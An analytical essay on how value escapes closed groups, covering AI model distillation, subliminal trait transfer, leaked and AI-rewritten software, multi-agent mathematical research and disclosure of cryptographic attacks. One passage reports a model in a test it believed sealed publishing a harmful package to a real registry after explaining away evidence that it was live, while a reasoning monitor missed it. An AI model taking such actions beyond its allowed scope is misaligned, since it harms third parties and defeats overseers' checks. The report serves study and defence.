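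Buying exchanges with other companies' models might have added little to DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million. At the prices and lengths in the table, the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek would have cost between about $5,000 and $94,000. Even if DeepSeek bought ten times as many from other companies, it would have paid about a million dollars at most. The NSA, CISA and FBI call the published figure misleading because it omits the true cost of the distilled data. That omission is large only if the true cost means what DeepSeek would have spent to develop the same abilities itself, which would not appear on any invoice.

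Whether value left without being paid for therefore depends on what Anthropic was selling. A customer who pays $38 for help with spreadsheets has paid in full. Anthropic's terms do not let Chinese companies train a competing model for that price, and it would presumably have refused a much higher offer. A sale that the owner would not make has no arm's-length price, and the advertised price of an answer is clearly not a substitute for one.

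### How payment data can help

A sandbox economy whose agents sold answers to outsiders would face the same problem, since its supervisor would see only money coming in for work delivered. Payment records can still help if someone compares them with other data. Anthropic noticed that DeepSeek's accounts had shared payment methods, identical usage patterns and coordinated timing. If one card pays for 300 supposedly unrelated accounts, that is a good reason to examine the prompts sent from them.

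The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend monitoring the ratio of subscription fees to usage. Many customers pay a fixed monthly fee, and the agencies accuse Chinese companies of saving money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers. A $200-a-month account that used $4,000 worth of answers at per-token prices would stand out. The ratio does not help detect distillation by customers who pay by the token, because their payments rise with their use. The agencies also suggest looking for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) lists comparing payment data across accounts as another defence.

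These signals can also implicate the wrong people or miss a distiller. Resellers sometimes divide one premium subscription among several customers, so ten students may be sharing an overused account. A distiller who spreads the work over 25,000 accounts can keep each one close to ordinary use.

A limit on volume should work better against distillation than it did for the one-bit verdict on the chemical process, because distillation requires many answers. In the $38 example, however, each account received only about 2.3 million tokens of output in 45 days. A programmer using a coding agent can exceed that, so a limit low enough to stop the campaign would also block some honest customers.

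Some distillers never deal with the provider. Uren describes "transfer stations", relay services that pass requests from Chinese users to American models and hide the requests' origin. Some sell their records of these conversations to model developers. A student in Shanghai might pay a station for help with a program, and the station might sell the conversation to an AI company a month later. The provider would see a genuine question from what looked like an ordinary subscriber, and the payment for the record would go to the station. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers this trade in conversations harder to stop than direct attacks.

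Providers can also make the answers less useful for training. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic introduced a feature in October 2026 that prevents users from altering a conversation's history, which some had done to extract its models' reasoning. The three agencies go further and recommend subtly altering the answers to suspected distillers. Hsiao (2026) notes in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers* that providers would do this without telling the user. If a provider had 10 million honest accounts and wrongly suspected one in 1,000, 10,000 customers would get worse answers and have no way of knowing why. The agencies write that advanced distillers test the quality of answers to detect such measures, so distillers might notice the change before honest customers do.

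### Traits hidden in unrelated data

All these defences depend on the provider being able to tell which answers would be useful to a student. Research on "subliminal learning", which Alex Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, gives a reason to doubt that it can. They instructed a teacher model to love owls, had it write lists of numbers, and filtered the lists so that only numbers remained. They then trained a student on the lists, starting from a copy of the same model. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before the training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

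A simple argument explains why this can happen when the two models start with the same parameters. Let the teacher's training shift its parameters by a small amount Δ. For any input x, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about J(x)Δ, where the matrix J(x) contains the effect of each parameter on each output. If a small training step reduces the squared difference between the two outputs, it changes the student's parameters by

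change = r × J(x)ᵀ J(x) Δ,

where r is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. The overlap between this change and the teacher's own shift is

Δ · change = r × |J(x)Δ|²,

which is never negative. Whatever the input is about, the step moves the student in the teacher's direction or leaves it where it was. The shift Δ contains the love of owls, so imitating the teacher's numbers can pass some of it on.

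In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, the effect largely disappeared when the teacher and student started from different models. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) used Pythia, a family of small open models built for research, and found that preferences still passed between models with different starting parameters, a different order of training data, or both. They also passed in both directions between models with 160 million and 410 million parameters, which cannot share starting parameters because they differ in size. The simple argument does not cover these cases. But Pythia models are closely related in other ways, so the results are weak evidence about transfer between, for instance, Claude and Kimi.

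*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that traits form clusters, so data from a teacher with one trait can also strengthen related traits in the student. A developer who tested the student only for the teacher's known trait could miss the others.

Most of this work concerns simple preferences, such as a favourite animal or colour, which are worth nothing to a competitor. Cloud and colleagues did transfer a modest skill in one test. A small network learned to read more than half of a set of handwritten digits correctly without training on any digits. It learned by imitating a teacher network's numerical outputs for meaningless images, and none of those outputs had been assigned to a digit. But the two networks started with the same parameters, and the student saw the teacher's exact numerical outputs, which buyers of a commercial model's text do not get. The work is not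 evidence that a competitor's model could learn programming from Claude's lists of numbers.

The findings limit what content inspection at a boundary can guarantee. A reviewer could read every line of the filtered lists, interpret them correctly, and find only numbers. The risk is greatest if agents inside a sandbox economy and models outside it come from the same open model. If outsiders will train on the data, the operator would do better to record which model produced it and restrict who may train on it. These measures help only while the operator can enforce the restriction, because an outsider with a copy of the data can train any model on it.

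### Whether distillation is theft

Sokhansanj argues that intellectual property law fits distillation badly because distillers do not break into a company's servers and take its model. The student's developer does not copy the teacher's code, and copyright does not protect text that a model writes without enough human authorship. Distillation does not in itself copy a patented method. Trade secret law protects information whose owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, but any customer can get a model's ordinary answers. A trade secret claim would be stronger if distillers had obtained a model's full hidden reasoning or its token probabilities, but Sokhansanj saw no evidence in July 2026 that they had.

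American law on computer fraud is more promising, because it concerns how people get access. Breaking a provider's terms of service is usually not enough to violate it. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court focused on whether a person had been allowed to see the information, not on why they wanted it. But a developer that returns under a false name after a provider has blocked it may have broken the law. Fedasiuk likewise wants the United States to punish the fraud but not distillation itself.

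This approach has the same strength and weakness as sanctions law. A prosecutor who can prove that an account was false does not have to estimate what the model's answers were worth. But a customer who used its real name, paid its bills and trained a competing model would only have breached a contract.

### Export controls and remote access

Export controls have long covered knowledge whether or not anyone pays for it. The US Export Administration Regulations apply to "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use certain goods and software. A company can release technology by letting a foreigner inspect an item that reveals it, or by talking or writing about it. An engineer who shows controlled drawings to a foreign visitor may need a licence even if the visitor pays nothing.

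Export rules are harder to apply to a model that customers use remotely, because the model's parameters and code stay on the provider's computers and the customer receives only answers. The Commerce Department has long said in advisory opinions that letting foreigners use software remotely is not in itself an export of that software, since they never receive a copy. An answer can still contain controlled technology, such as instructions for making certain advanced chips. But a distiller buying spreadsheet analyses receives no controlled technology, and no single answer contains the capability that the distiller eventually trains into its own model.

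In 2026 the US government used export controls to restrict access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic announced on 30 June that the government had lifted the controls. Uren thinks the controls would probably have prevented Chinese distillation, but only because they effectively stopped everyone from using the models. A rule for remote access has to separate distillers from other customers, and distillers use false accounts to prevent that.

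Another option is the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods and technology. Just Security proposes adding DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, mainly to deter distillation. It concedes that listed companies could still reach American computing power through intermediaries or data centres in Southeast Asia, and that some earlier targets set up unlisted subsidiaries within weeks. It also warns that China could retaliate by restricting critical minerals. According to Uren, the Trump administration shelved a plan in June to list more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, to avoid raising tensions. Zhou reports that as of October the government had listed no company over distillation.

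### Bills before Congress

The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283) would require the government to assess foreign distillation attacks on closed American models. It would also create a public list of attackers and authorise the government to place them on the Entity List and sanction them, according to a summary by FDD Action (2026), which supports the bill. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43–0 after a session on 22 April 2026, according to IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*. It had not become law by mid-November, when Hansen (2026) was still urging its passage in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*.

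The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) supports the bill's purpose but objects that its definition of extraction relies too heavily on breaches of terms of service. Providers write those terms, so a broad definition could let them decide which uses of their models' answers the government punishes.

The AI Cyber Defense Act, a milder bill that appeared in October, would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write voluntary guidance on preventing distillation by organisations from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Johnson notes that the institute would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the sharing that has helped open models develop. Both bills will lapse unless they become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

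## Software that leaves by copying or rewriting

An AI system can now write a new program that does the same job as an old one. Ordinary software can therefore leave indirectly, much as a model's capabilities can be distilled without access to its files. Software can also leave more simply, when somebody publishes the wrong file.

### A debugging file in a public package

Programmers install Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, from npm, a public registry of JavaScript software. Anthropic keeps the source code private and publishes a compressed, scrambled version that runs normally but is hard to read.

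On 31 March 2026 the security researcher Chaofan Shou noticed that version 2.1.88 of Claude Code contained a source map, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026). A source map is a debugging file that links scrambled code to the original. This one was 59.8 megabytes, and TechSpot reports that anyone could use it to reconstruct roughly 512,000 lines of code. Anthropic withdrew the package, but people had already made more than 40,000 copies of the code on GitHub, according to *Inside Claude Code*. Anthropic called the exposure "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach".

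The harness that runs the model got out, but the model stayed on Anthropic's computers. Customers could already run the harness, so outsiders mainly gained the ability to read its code, including code for features Anthropic had not released. A competitor could use a design idea from it without copying any code. Nobody paid for any of this, and subscription records from that day would have looked normal.

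A gate on outgoing files might have missed the problem too, because Anthropic meant to publish the package and only one file in it was wrong. A release review could have caught it by comparing the package's files with a list of those allowed out. That check doesn't require estimating the code's value, but it has to run on every release. NDTV's *Anthropic's AI Coding Tool Leaks Its Own Source Code* reports that a similar exposure occurred in 2025 and that the problem came back after Anthropic fixed it.

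### A package from a test that was supposed to be sealed

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) describes a model that published a harmful package in the main public registry of Python software. Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulated security exercise without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Fifteen real systems ran the package during the hour or so before the registry's automatic checks removed it.

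No payment was involved. The package was an attack rather than a useful product, so the incident isn't evidence of lost value. It is evidence that software can cross the boundary, and a valuable program could have left through the same connection. Anthropic discovered the upload later, in a review of 141,006 test runs.

In September, Anthropic concluded that the model had explained away considerable evidence that it was on the real internet. When the company tested new monitors on the records, one that read the model's reasoning missed the incident because that reasoning led it to classify everything as simulated. Monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen did better. Checking before the exercise whether the test machines could reach the internet would have been the simplest safeguard.

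### Rebuilding Next.js in a week

A program's function can also leave when someone rewrites the program, even if its files stay where they are. In February 2026 Cloudflare, which hosts websites and other online services, rebuilt Next.js, a popular open-source framework for making websites. Next.js applications had to be converted before they could run on Cloudflare's servers, which was awkward, and the company had already tried and failed to write its own version of the framework.

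In *How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week*, Steve Faulkner, an engineering manager, describes the second attempt. He spent a couple of hours planning the design with Claude and then assigned it one task at a time. Claude wrote the code and the tests. If the tests passed, the code was merged, and if they failed, Claude got the error messages and tried again. Basic pages worked by the first evening. The whole project took one person less than a week, with more than 800 AI sessions and about $1,100 in model fees, not counting Faulkner's pay.

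The result, called vinext, covered 94% of the Next.js programming interface by Cloudflare's count. It had more than 1,700 code tests and 380 browser tests, some taken directly from the Next.js project. On a sample application with 33 routes, the fastest version of vinext finished a build in 1.67 seconds, compared with 7.38 seconds for Next.js, and the code it sent to browsers was 57% smaller. These figures don't measure how well vinext serves visitors.

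Cloudflare labelled vinext experimental and had not tried it with heavy traffic, although a test version of one US government website was already using it. Unlike Next.js, it could not yet prepare static pages in advance. Claude sometimes wrote plausible code that did not behave like Next.js, and Faulkner regularly had to redirect it.

Faulkner thinks the project worked because Next.js has thorough documentation and tests, the model's training data covered the framework, and an existing build tool could do much of the hard work. The tests let a program check whether the copy behaved like the original. Developers publish documentation and tests to help users and contributors, but others can use them as the specification for a replacement.

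Next.js is open source, and Claude sometimes read its internal code to track down a bug, so the case does not prove that the interface and tests alone would have been enough. But an owner who hides both the code and the tests can still reveal a lot by selling access. For example, a customer of the program that shortens the time ships wait at a port could run it on 10,000 lists of arriving ships, save the schedules, and use them to test a replacement.

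### The dispute over chardet

Chardet is a Python library that detects the character encoding of text. Mark Pilgrim released it in 2006 under the LGPL, a "copyleft" licence. Anyone may use and change the code for free, but if they distribute a modified version, they must do so under the same terms. The author therefore receives a promise about future sharing, rather than money, in return for the code.

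On 2 March 2026 Dan Blanchard, who had maintained the Python library chardet since 2012, released a version that Claude had written in five days. He wanted to make the library faster and to get rid of its LGPL licence, which had kept it out of Python's standard library. The new version carried the MIT licence, which, unlike the LGPL, doesn't require modified versions to keep the same licence.

The new version is 41 times faster than the old one and identifies the encoding of 96.8% of 2,179 test files, according to chardet's *Changelog* (2026). The size of the accuracy gain is unclear, because the changelog reports 2.3 percentage points, which implies about 94.5% for the old version, while Blanchard puts the old version at 88%. Some features meant to keep the new version compatible with the old one had bugs that took weeks to fix.

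Pilgrim objected that Blanchard had no right to change the licence after "ample exposure" to the original code. Companies that want to rebuild a program safely often use a clean room, in which one team studies the original and writes a specification, and another team that has never seen the code works from the specification. Blanchard concedes that the chardet rewrite only approximated this. Claude started in an empty folder with instructions not to look at the old code, but its subagents read some of it after the detection engine was finished, including a complete file of 567 lines. Blanchard also pointed Claude to a few old files, nearly all of which Blanchard had written.

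Claude had also seen chardet in training. When Blanchard asked it to describe the old design from memory, it did so in detail, with some errors. Session logs can show when an agent opens a file, but not when it draws on something it learned in training.

### Whether a rewrite is a derivative work

The LGPL's condition applies to the new version only if it is a derivative work, meaning one based on the original in a way that copyright covers. Copyright protects how a program is written and organised, but not what it does. Following a 1992 case, *Computer Associates v. Altai*, American courts exclude ideas, standard techniques and anything the task requires, then compare what is left of the original with the new version.

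Blanchard argues that the new library contains nothing protected from the old one. The old library ran dozens of detectors in parallel, while the new one passes text through 12 stages in sequence. Richard Fontana, who helped write version 3 of the LGPL, saw no basis for applying the licence because nobody had identified protected material that survived. Willison (2026) quotes Fontana's view in *Can coding agents relicense open source through a “clean room” implementation*, and Meeker, in *The Chardet Controversy*, considers it probably right.

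Corbet (2026) argues in *The relicensing of chardet* that if an AI system had translated the library into Lisp, a very different programming language, most people would still call the translation derivative, even though the two texts would have had little in common. Blanchard knew of no court ruling on an AI-assisted rewrite.

*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) argues that AI has made it cheap to replace copyleft code, whether or not the courts end up allowing it. The owner of the original has no claim if the courts allow it, and otherwise still has to find the rewrite and prove where it came from.

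### Why text comparison fails

Blanchard's main evidence was a score from JPlag, a plagiarism detector that ignores names and layout and looks for shared sequences of code. The highest similarity it found between the old and new versions was 1.3%. In *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting*, Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues (2026) tested how much such a score can prove. They gave AI agents the original code of six copyleft projects and had them rewrite it, so a low score could not mean that an agent had worked independently.

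In a first set of 15 rewrites of one project, the initial draft took a median of 18 minutes, and every rewrite passed behavioural tests after repairs. The researchers then asked for 54 complete redesigns across the six projects. Forty-two had an average similarity below 25%, including six below 5%. Thirty-four of the 42 also passed the tests, but the tests ran only 20% to 58% of the lines in each original, so the redesigns could have been missing some features.

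The scores also varied widely when the researchers repeated exactly the same procedure. A developer who wanted a low score could keep trying. If each attempt had the same 6/54 = 1/9 chance of falling below 5%, the probability of at least one success in ten attempts would be

1 − (8/9)^10 ≈ 0.69.

Ten first drafts at 18 minutes each would take three hours, plus time for repairs. The real chance differs between projects, but publishing only the best score is misleading. A score like Blanchard's is therefore weak evidence that chardet is not derivative, though none of this shows that it is.

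Moumoula and colleagues also looked for subtler traces, such as distinctive numbers and phrases. The rewrites kept 48% of these details, 35 percentage points more than unrelated projects shared with the originals. But programs the researchers wrote for the same tasks without using the originals often shared about as many details with them as the rewrites did. Two programs that translate scientific papers may use the same file formats and outside libraries because the job requires them.

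*Launder-Bench* (Hu, Pu and colleagues, 2026) tested a procedure closer to a clean room. An agent turned each program into specifications and tests, then rebuilt it with the source code hidden. The best detector that could handle all the programs scored 0.66 at telling related pairs from unrelated ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Given a rewrite and 20 possible sources, it ranked the right one first 22% of the time, compared with 5% for a random choice. Only 1% of rewrites both had their source ranked first and were more similar to it than independent programs in the same field were.

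Copy detection can still catch less thorough changes. *Detection of LLM-assisted Code Plagiarism Using k-gram Software Birthmarks* (Fedorov, Monden and colleagues, 2026) found that comparing characteristic short sequences remained effective for Java programs that AI models had paraphrased. Paraphrasing probably leaves more of the original intact than rebuilding from a specification. A registry should therefore keep looking for copied text but not treat a clean result as proof of origin.

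Records of how a program was written are more informative. An operator could keep an insider list of agents with access to a program's source code and require a review before they release anything that does the same job. Blanchard could give a detailed account of the files Claude read because the session transcripts survived. But an outsider who rebuilds a program elsewhere controls the logs and can delete them.

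Licence terms can help where copyright doesn't apply. The port program's owner could make customers promise not to use its schedules to build a competing product. But the promise binds only those who agreed to it, and the owner would still need evidence to enforce it against a customer who secretly built a replacement.

### What free code is worth

Open-source software shows how much useful code can spread without payment. Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou estimated its worth in *The Value of Open Source Software* (2024), a study sponsored by the Linux Foundation. They counted the lines in widely used packages and used a standard model, COCOMO II, to estimate how many hours programmers would need to write each one, as The Stack explains. If cᵢ is the resulting labour cost of package i and nᵢ is the number of companies that use it, then

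cost of writing everything once = Σᵢ cᵢ,

cost if every user writes its own = Σᵢ nᵢ × cᵢ.

A package that costs $200,000 to write and has 5,000 corporate users adds $200,000 to the first sum and $1 billion to the second. *Questioning “The Value of Open Source Software”* (Whitacre, 2024) criticises the second calculation and points to an alternative in the study's appendix.

| What happens if the software disappears | Estimate |
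|---|---|
| Somebody rewrites each package once and everyone shares it | $4.15 billion |
| Every company rewrites each package it uses | $8.8 trillion |
| One firm recreates each package and sells it | $177 million |

The first figure is the cost of writing the software once, which doesn't depend on how useful the software is. The second is about 2,100 times larger because it assumes that thousands of companies would each write the same program separately. Whitacre objects that somebody would write it once and sell copies. Neither figure is a market price, because neither is based on what buyers would pay or competing sellers would charge. The third estimate is based on a hypothetical sale, but it is only about 4% of the first figure, so it can hardly measure the full benefit to users either.

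If AI rewriting cut the cost of writing every package by 90%, the first two estimates would fall to $415 million and $880 billion, although the software would be just as useful. The arm's-length price of a program would probably fall too, because a buyer who can rebuild it for a few thousand dollars will not pay much more for a licence. Measured by that price, a cheap rewrite takes less unpaid value from the owner than the program's usefulness suggests, but the owner can also charge less for the program.

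### When an unpaid exit is a gain

Open-source developers chose to give their software away, and companies around the world benefit. If the boundary counted every unpaid exit as a loss, it would count these benefits as losses too. As with hoarded data, society can be better off even when software leaves without its owner's consent.

Suppose agents in a sandbox economy spend $1 million developing a program. It would be worth $50,000 to each of 100 outside companies and $10,000 to each of another 300. If the owner has to charge everyone the same price, selling at $50,000 brings in $5 million and selling at $10,000 brings in $4 million. The owner therefore charges $50,000, and the other 300 companies go without.

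If the code escapes before the first sale, the owner loses $5 million in revenue. The 100 larger users keep that money, and the 300 smaller ones gain use worth $3 million. Society is $3 million better off. But if the owner had expected the code to escape, it would not have spent the $1 million, and all 400 companies would have gone without the program. Open-source developers write a great deal of valuable code without planning to sell it, so this danger is greatest for programs that nobody would write except to sell.

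## Research results produced by closed teams of agents

A team of agents working on an open mathematical problem produces only information, and the most valuable part may fit in one sentence. AI companies already run such teams under tight restrictions. One company owns all the agents in a team, sets their goals and has them share findings instead of selling them. The teams are therefore not agent economies, and they provide no evidence about prices between agents or about how well agents with different owners would keep secrets from each other. But the operator of an agent economy would face the same difficulty wherever results, rumours and inspectors' reports pass between a closed group and everyone else.

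### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the $1 million Millennium Prize Problems asks whether the speed of a three-dimensional flow that starts smooth can grow without limit in a finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the search. The company asked some groups of agents to prove that flows stay smooth and others to prove that they can break down. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their group. Nearly 100 of them first settled a related question about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution, and used Codex to pass useful ideas between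 groups. The successful group had about 10,000 agents and finished 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model took 17 more hours to write the proof in a form that a computer could check.

The work on Navier–Stokes took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens of output. OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). That fits Willison's calculation of $15 million for the 300 billion tokens used on all the problems, at the public rates for GPT-6 Astra. At those rates, Navier–Stokes alone would have cost $6.5 million.

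A person reading one message a minute would need 45,000 hours, or more than 20 working years, to read all 2.7 million. Reviewing everything inside such a group is therefore impractical, but people can still review the finished proof before it leaves. OpenAI gave the proof away and said it did not intend to claim the prize, so its accounts would show a large computing bill and no sale.

### Tracing where an idea came from

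Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had spent about a year studying fluid flows subject to an outside force. Scientific American reports that they took this approach, known as forcing, from earlier work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, and used it on 15 August to show that the Euler equations can break down. Buckmaster says OpenAI began using the method after hearing of this unpublished work. He knew of almost nobody else using it and doubts that a model given only the problem would find it in a few days. The pair had also put their drafts into Codex, but Buckmaster says he does not know whether OpenAI used their data.

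OpenAI agrees that a rumour prompted its effort, which began on 1 September, but says it learned only later that the rumour was about Buckmaster and Alpöge. It denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before publication. In its announcement, OpenAI said it was unlikely, but not impossible, that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* quotes a firmer denial, which rules out any influence on the system from Buckmaster's Codex prompts of the previous two months. Those two months include the August breakthrough but not most of the year's earlier work.

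The proofs do not settle the matter. OpenAI's agents solved the Euler problem without an outside force, which is a different result from the pair's, but their Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to the pair's, according to Scientific American. This similarity could have arisen in several ways, which would leave very different records.

| Possible source of the method | Record it would leave |
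|---|---|
| The official problem, two versions of which allow an outside force | OpenAI's prompts |
| Published papers by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa | Logs of what the agents read, unless the model knew the papers from training |
| A rumour that included the method | Perhaps a message between staff, perhaps nothing |
| Drafts that the pair typed into Codex | Training records, if anyone can still link de-identified data to a user |

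Similarity is weak evidence of copying if independent work would often produce the same result. Suppose an investigator in another dispute thinks there is a 20% chance that one team copied another. If copying would produce a similar method 90% of the time and independent work 60% of the time, finding a similar method raises that chance only to about 27%. OpenAI set some agents to work on the versions that allow a force, so any successful solution was likely to include one. An unusual intermediate step or a mistake that appears in both proofs would be much better evidence of copying.

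OpenAI has the opposite difficulty of showing that it did not receive an idea. It offered to let the pair see all its prompts. Prompts can show what people told the agents, but not everything the model had learned in training, as the chardet dispute also illustrated. Payment records are no more useful, since the only known payments between the two sides were Buckmaster's for Codex. If his drafts did help the model, they reached OpenAI through a service he paid for.

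Researchers can protect their claim to have found a result first by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of a draft, a short code that is computed from the text but reveals nothing about it. In a dispute, they release the draft and anyone can check that it matches the fingerprint. An agent economy could do this automatically for every result. The fingerprint would prove who had the result by a certain date, but not whether anyone else copied it.

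### The value of a rumour

Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved the forced Euler problem, but OpenAI heard a false rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium Prize problems, which are harder. The rumour helped persuade OpenAI to try, although the company also cites a sharp improvement in its own model.

News that something is possible can be valuable even without the method, because people can use it to decide where to spend money. Suppose a company would gain $100 million from a result and an attempt costs $6.5 million. If the company thinks an attempt has a 3% chance of success, its expected gain is $3 million, which is less than the cost. Then it hears that someone else has succeeded and raises its estimate to 20%. The expected gain is now $20 million, or $13.5 million after costs.

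Blocking every file and payment would not have stopped this news, because an employee can pass it on in conversation. The leak is also hard to prove, because the recipient still has to do the work, and everything in the final result may be their own.

### An attack on a signature scheme

A digital signature is made with a sender's private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check who sent the message and whether it has been altered. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for signatures designed to resist quantum computers. It had survived two years of expert review when Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves the strength of its keys. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) puts the cost at about $100,000. The research took about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found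 New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*.

Halving the strength of a key does much more than halve the work of breaking it. An attacker needs about 2^128 steps to break a key with 128 bits of strength, but only about 2^64 to break one with 64 bits, which is about 18 billion billion times fewer.

Anthropic published the attack on 28 July 2026, and HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day, according to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (PostQuantum.com, 2026). Nobody was using HAWK to protect real systems, so publication prevented future harm and did little damage. Someone who found the attack and kept it secret until banks and governments had adopted HAWK would have had something far more valuable. In either case, the payment records would have shown about $100,000 for the use of a model.

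An attack like this is also easy to prove. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, points out in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that anyone can run the code against a weaker version of HAWK and check that it recovers keys and signs chosen messages. The discoverer could also keep the code private and forge a signature on any message a sceptic picked. The sceptic would then learn that the attack works but not how. That can be enough to start a search, as it was with the Navier–Stokes rumour.

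### A warning without a method

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact timing of the discoveries. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when.

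The statement gives defenders a reason to move faster to the government's newer standards for resisting quantum computers, which the weaknesses do not affect. Both companies now plan to finish their own move in the first half of 2027. Attackers can also learn from the statement that the weaknesses are in the mathematics, so they need not search for faulty software or examine the newer standards. The companies judged the warning to be worth this risk, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

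Bitcoin owners had particular reason to worry. They authorise payments with signatures based on elliptic curves, which much current cryptography uses. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that the joint statement does not say whether the weaknesses affect these signatures. Anyone who could work out private keys from public ones could spend other people's coins. 凤凰网's *AI加密安全担忧冲击币圈* (2026), a Chinese report based on CoinDesk's coverage, cites a Standard Chartered analyst's estimate that about 2 million bitcoins are in wallets whose public keys are visible. At $44,600 each, these would be worth about $89 billion, but a thief could never collect that much because the price would collapse once people noticed the thefts. The same report found no public evidence that anyone has broken Bitcoin's cryptography.

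### How much of Bitcoin's fall the news explains

Most of that week's fall in Bitcoin's price came before the joint statement. On 2 December the NSA called for faster upgrades, citing disclosures by AI companies. A separate government notice the same day said there was no "immediate and widespread threat" (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026, *The world is not ending*). Bitcoin then fell nearly 15%, from close to $60,000 to just below $51,000 (Roberts, 2026, *Coinbase CEO declares Code Red*).

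Bitcoin fell about 10% in 30 minutes on the evening of 4 December, according to Berkowitz's *Crypto collapse wipes out $200 billion in a day* (2026). Early the next day it reached $40,906.74, according to EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Falls to $40,906.74, On Course for Worst Week* (2026), about a third below its peak of $61,243 on 1 December. The joint statement came out around midday in Washington. The price rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700 and lost the gain by mid-afternoon.

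Bitcoin was already falling before the NSA's warning. Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls below $41,000 in steepest weekly drop since at least 2022* (2026) puts its low at about half its level on 4 November, so it had lost roughly $20,000 before the warning, about as much as it lost afterwards. Mark Moss, a market commentator quoted in EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Falls as Quantum-Security Concerns Meet Leverage and Liquidity Strain* (2026), points to record withdrawals of $6.2 billion from Bitcoin funds in November and a general shortage of cash for investment. BNN Bloomberg's *Bitcoin tumbles nearly 14% as encryption alert dents sentiment* (2026) reports that investors also expected interest rates to rise, which tends to hurt risky assets.

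Borrowing made the fall steeper. A trader who buys $100,000 of bitcoin with $10,000 of savings and a $90,000 loan loses all the savings if the price drops 10%. The lender then forces a sale, which pushes the price down further and leads to more forced sales. In the 24 hours before CoinDesk's report, such forced sales and similar closures exceeded $4.48 billion across the cryptocurrency market.

The warning still probably set off the December fall. The Standard's *Bitcoin slides after encryption alert, Nvidia dips as CEO grilled* reports that shares in the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks rose 13.5% and 14% on the same news. A general retreat from risk would not explain those gains. But traders were also reacting to other news. Someone had moved 200 bitcoins out of wallets untouched for 17 years, and a claim that OpenAI had found a way for ordinary computers to match quantum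 ones was circulating until OpenAI researchers denied it. Prices alone are not enough to separate the effect of the real discovery from that of the rumours and the forced sales.

Someone who knew on 1 December that the warning was coming could have bet $1 million on a fall and made about $150,000 within two days. Investigators look for bets like that, but a rival laboratory that quietly started its own search would not have placed one.

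### Inspectors who have to see the evidence

Outside oversight can also release information from a closed group. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had access to internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative because, it said, the evidence could accelerate other developers.

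The concern is reasonable. Suppose the evidence showed that agents save months on one kind of experiment and no time on another. A competitor could move its own agents to the first kind the day the report came out, and it would neither owe nor pay Anthropic anything.

But a company that chooses the redactions can also hide whatever embarrasses it and give the same reason. METR separately said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration, which suggests that outsiders can't rely on a developer's account alone. Most of the best evidence is missing, so readers have to trust METR's judgement instead of checking it. The redactions also leave the headline finding in place, so a competitor can still read that AI probably caused most of a doubling in speed and learn that the approach works.

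An agent economy would need similar inspectors, who could remember secrets and disclose them elsewhere. The operator could let a second evaluator see the full evidence and report whether the redactions hid anything that would change the conclusion. It could also set an expiry date for each redaction, since most research secrets lose their commercial value within a few years. Both measures assume that the evaluators keep what they see confidential.

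### How much innovators keep

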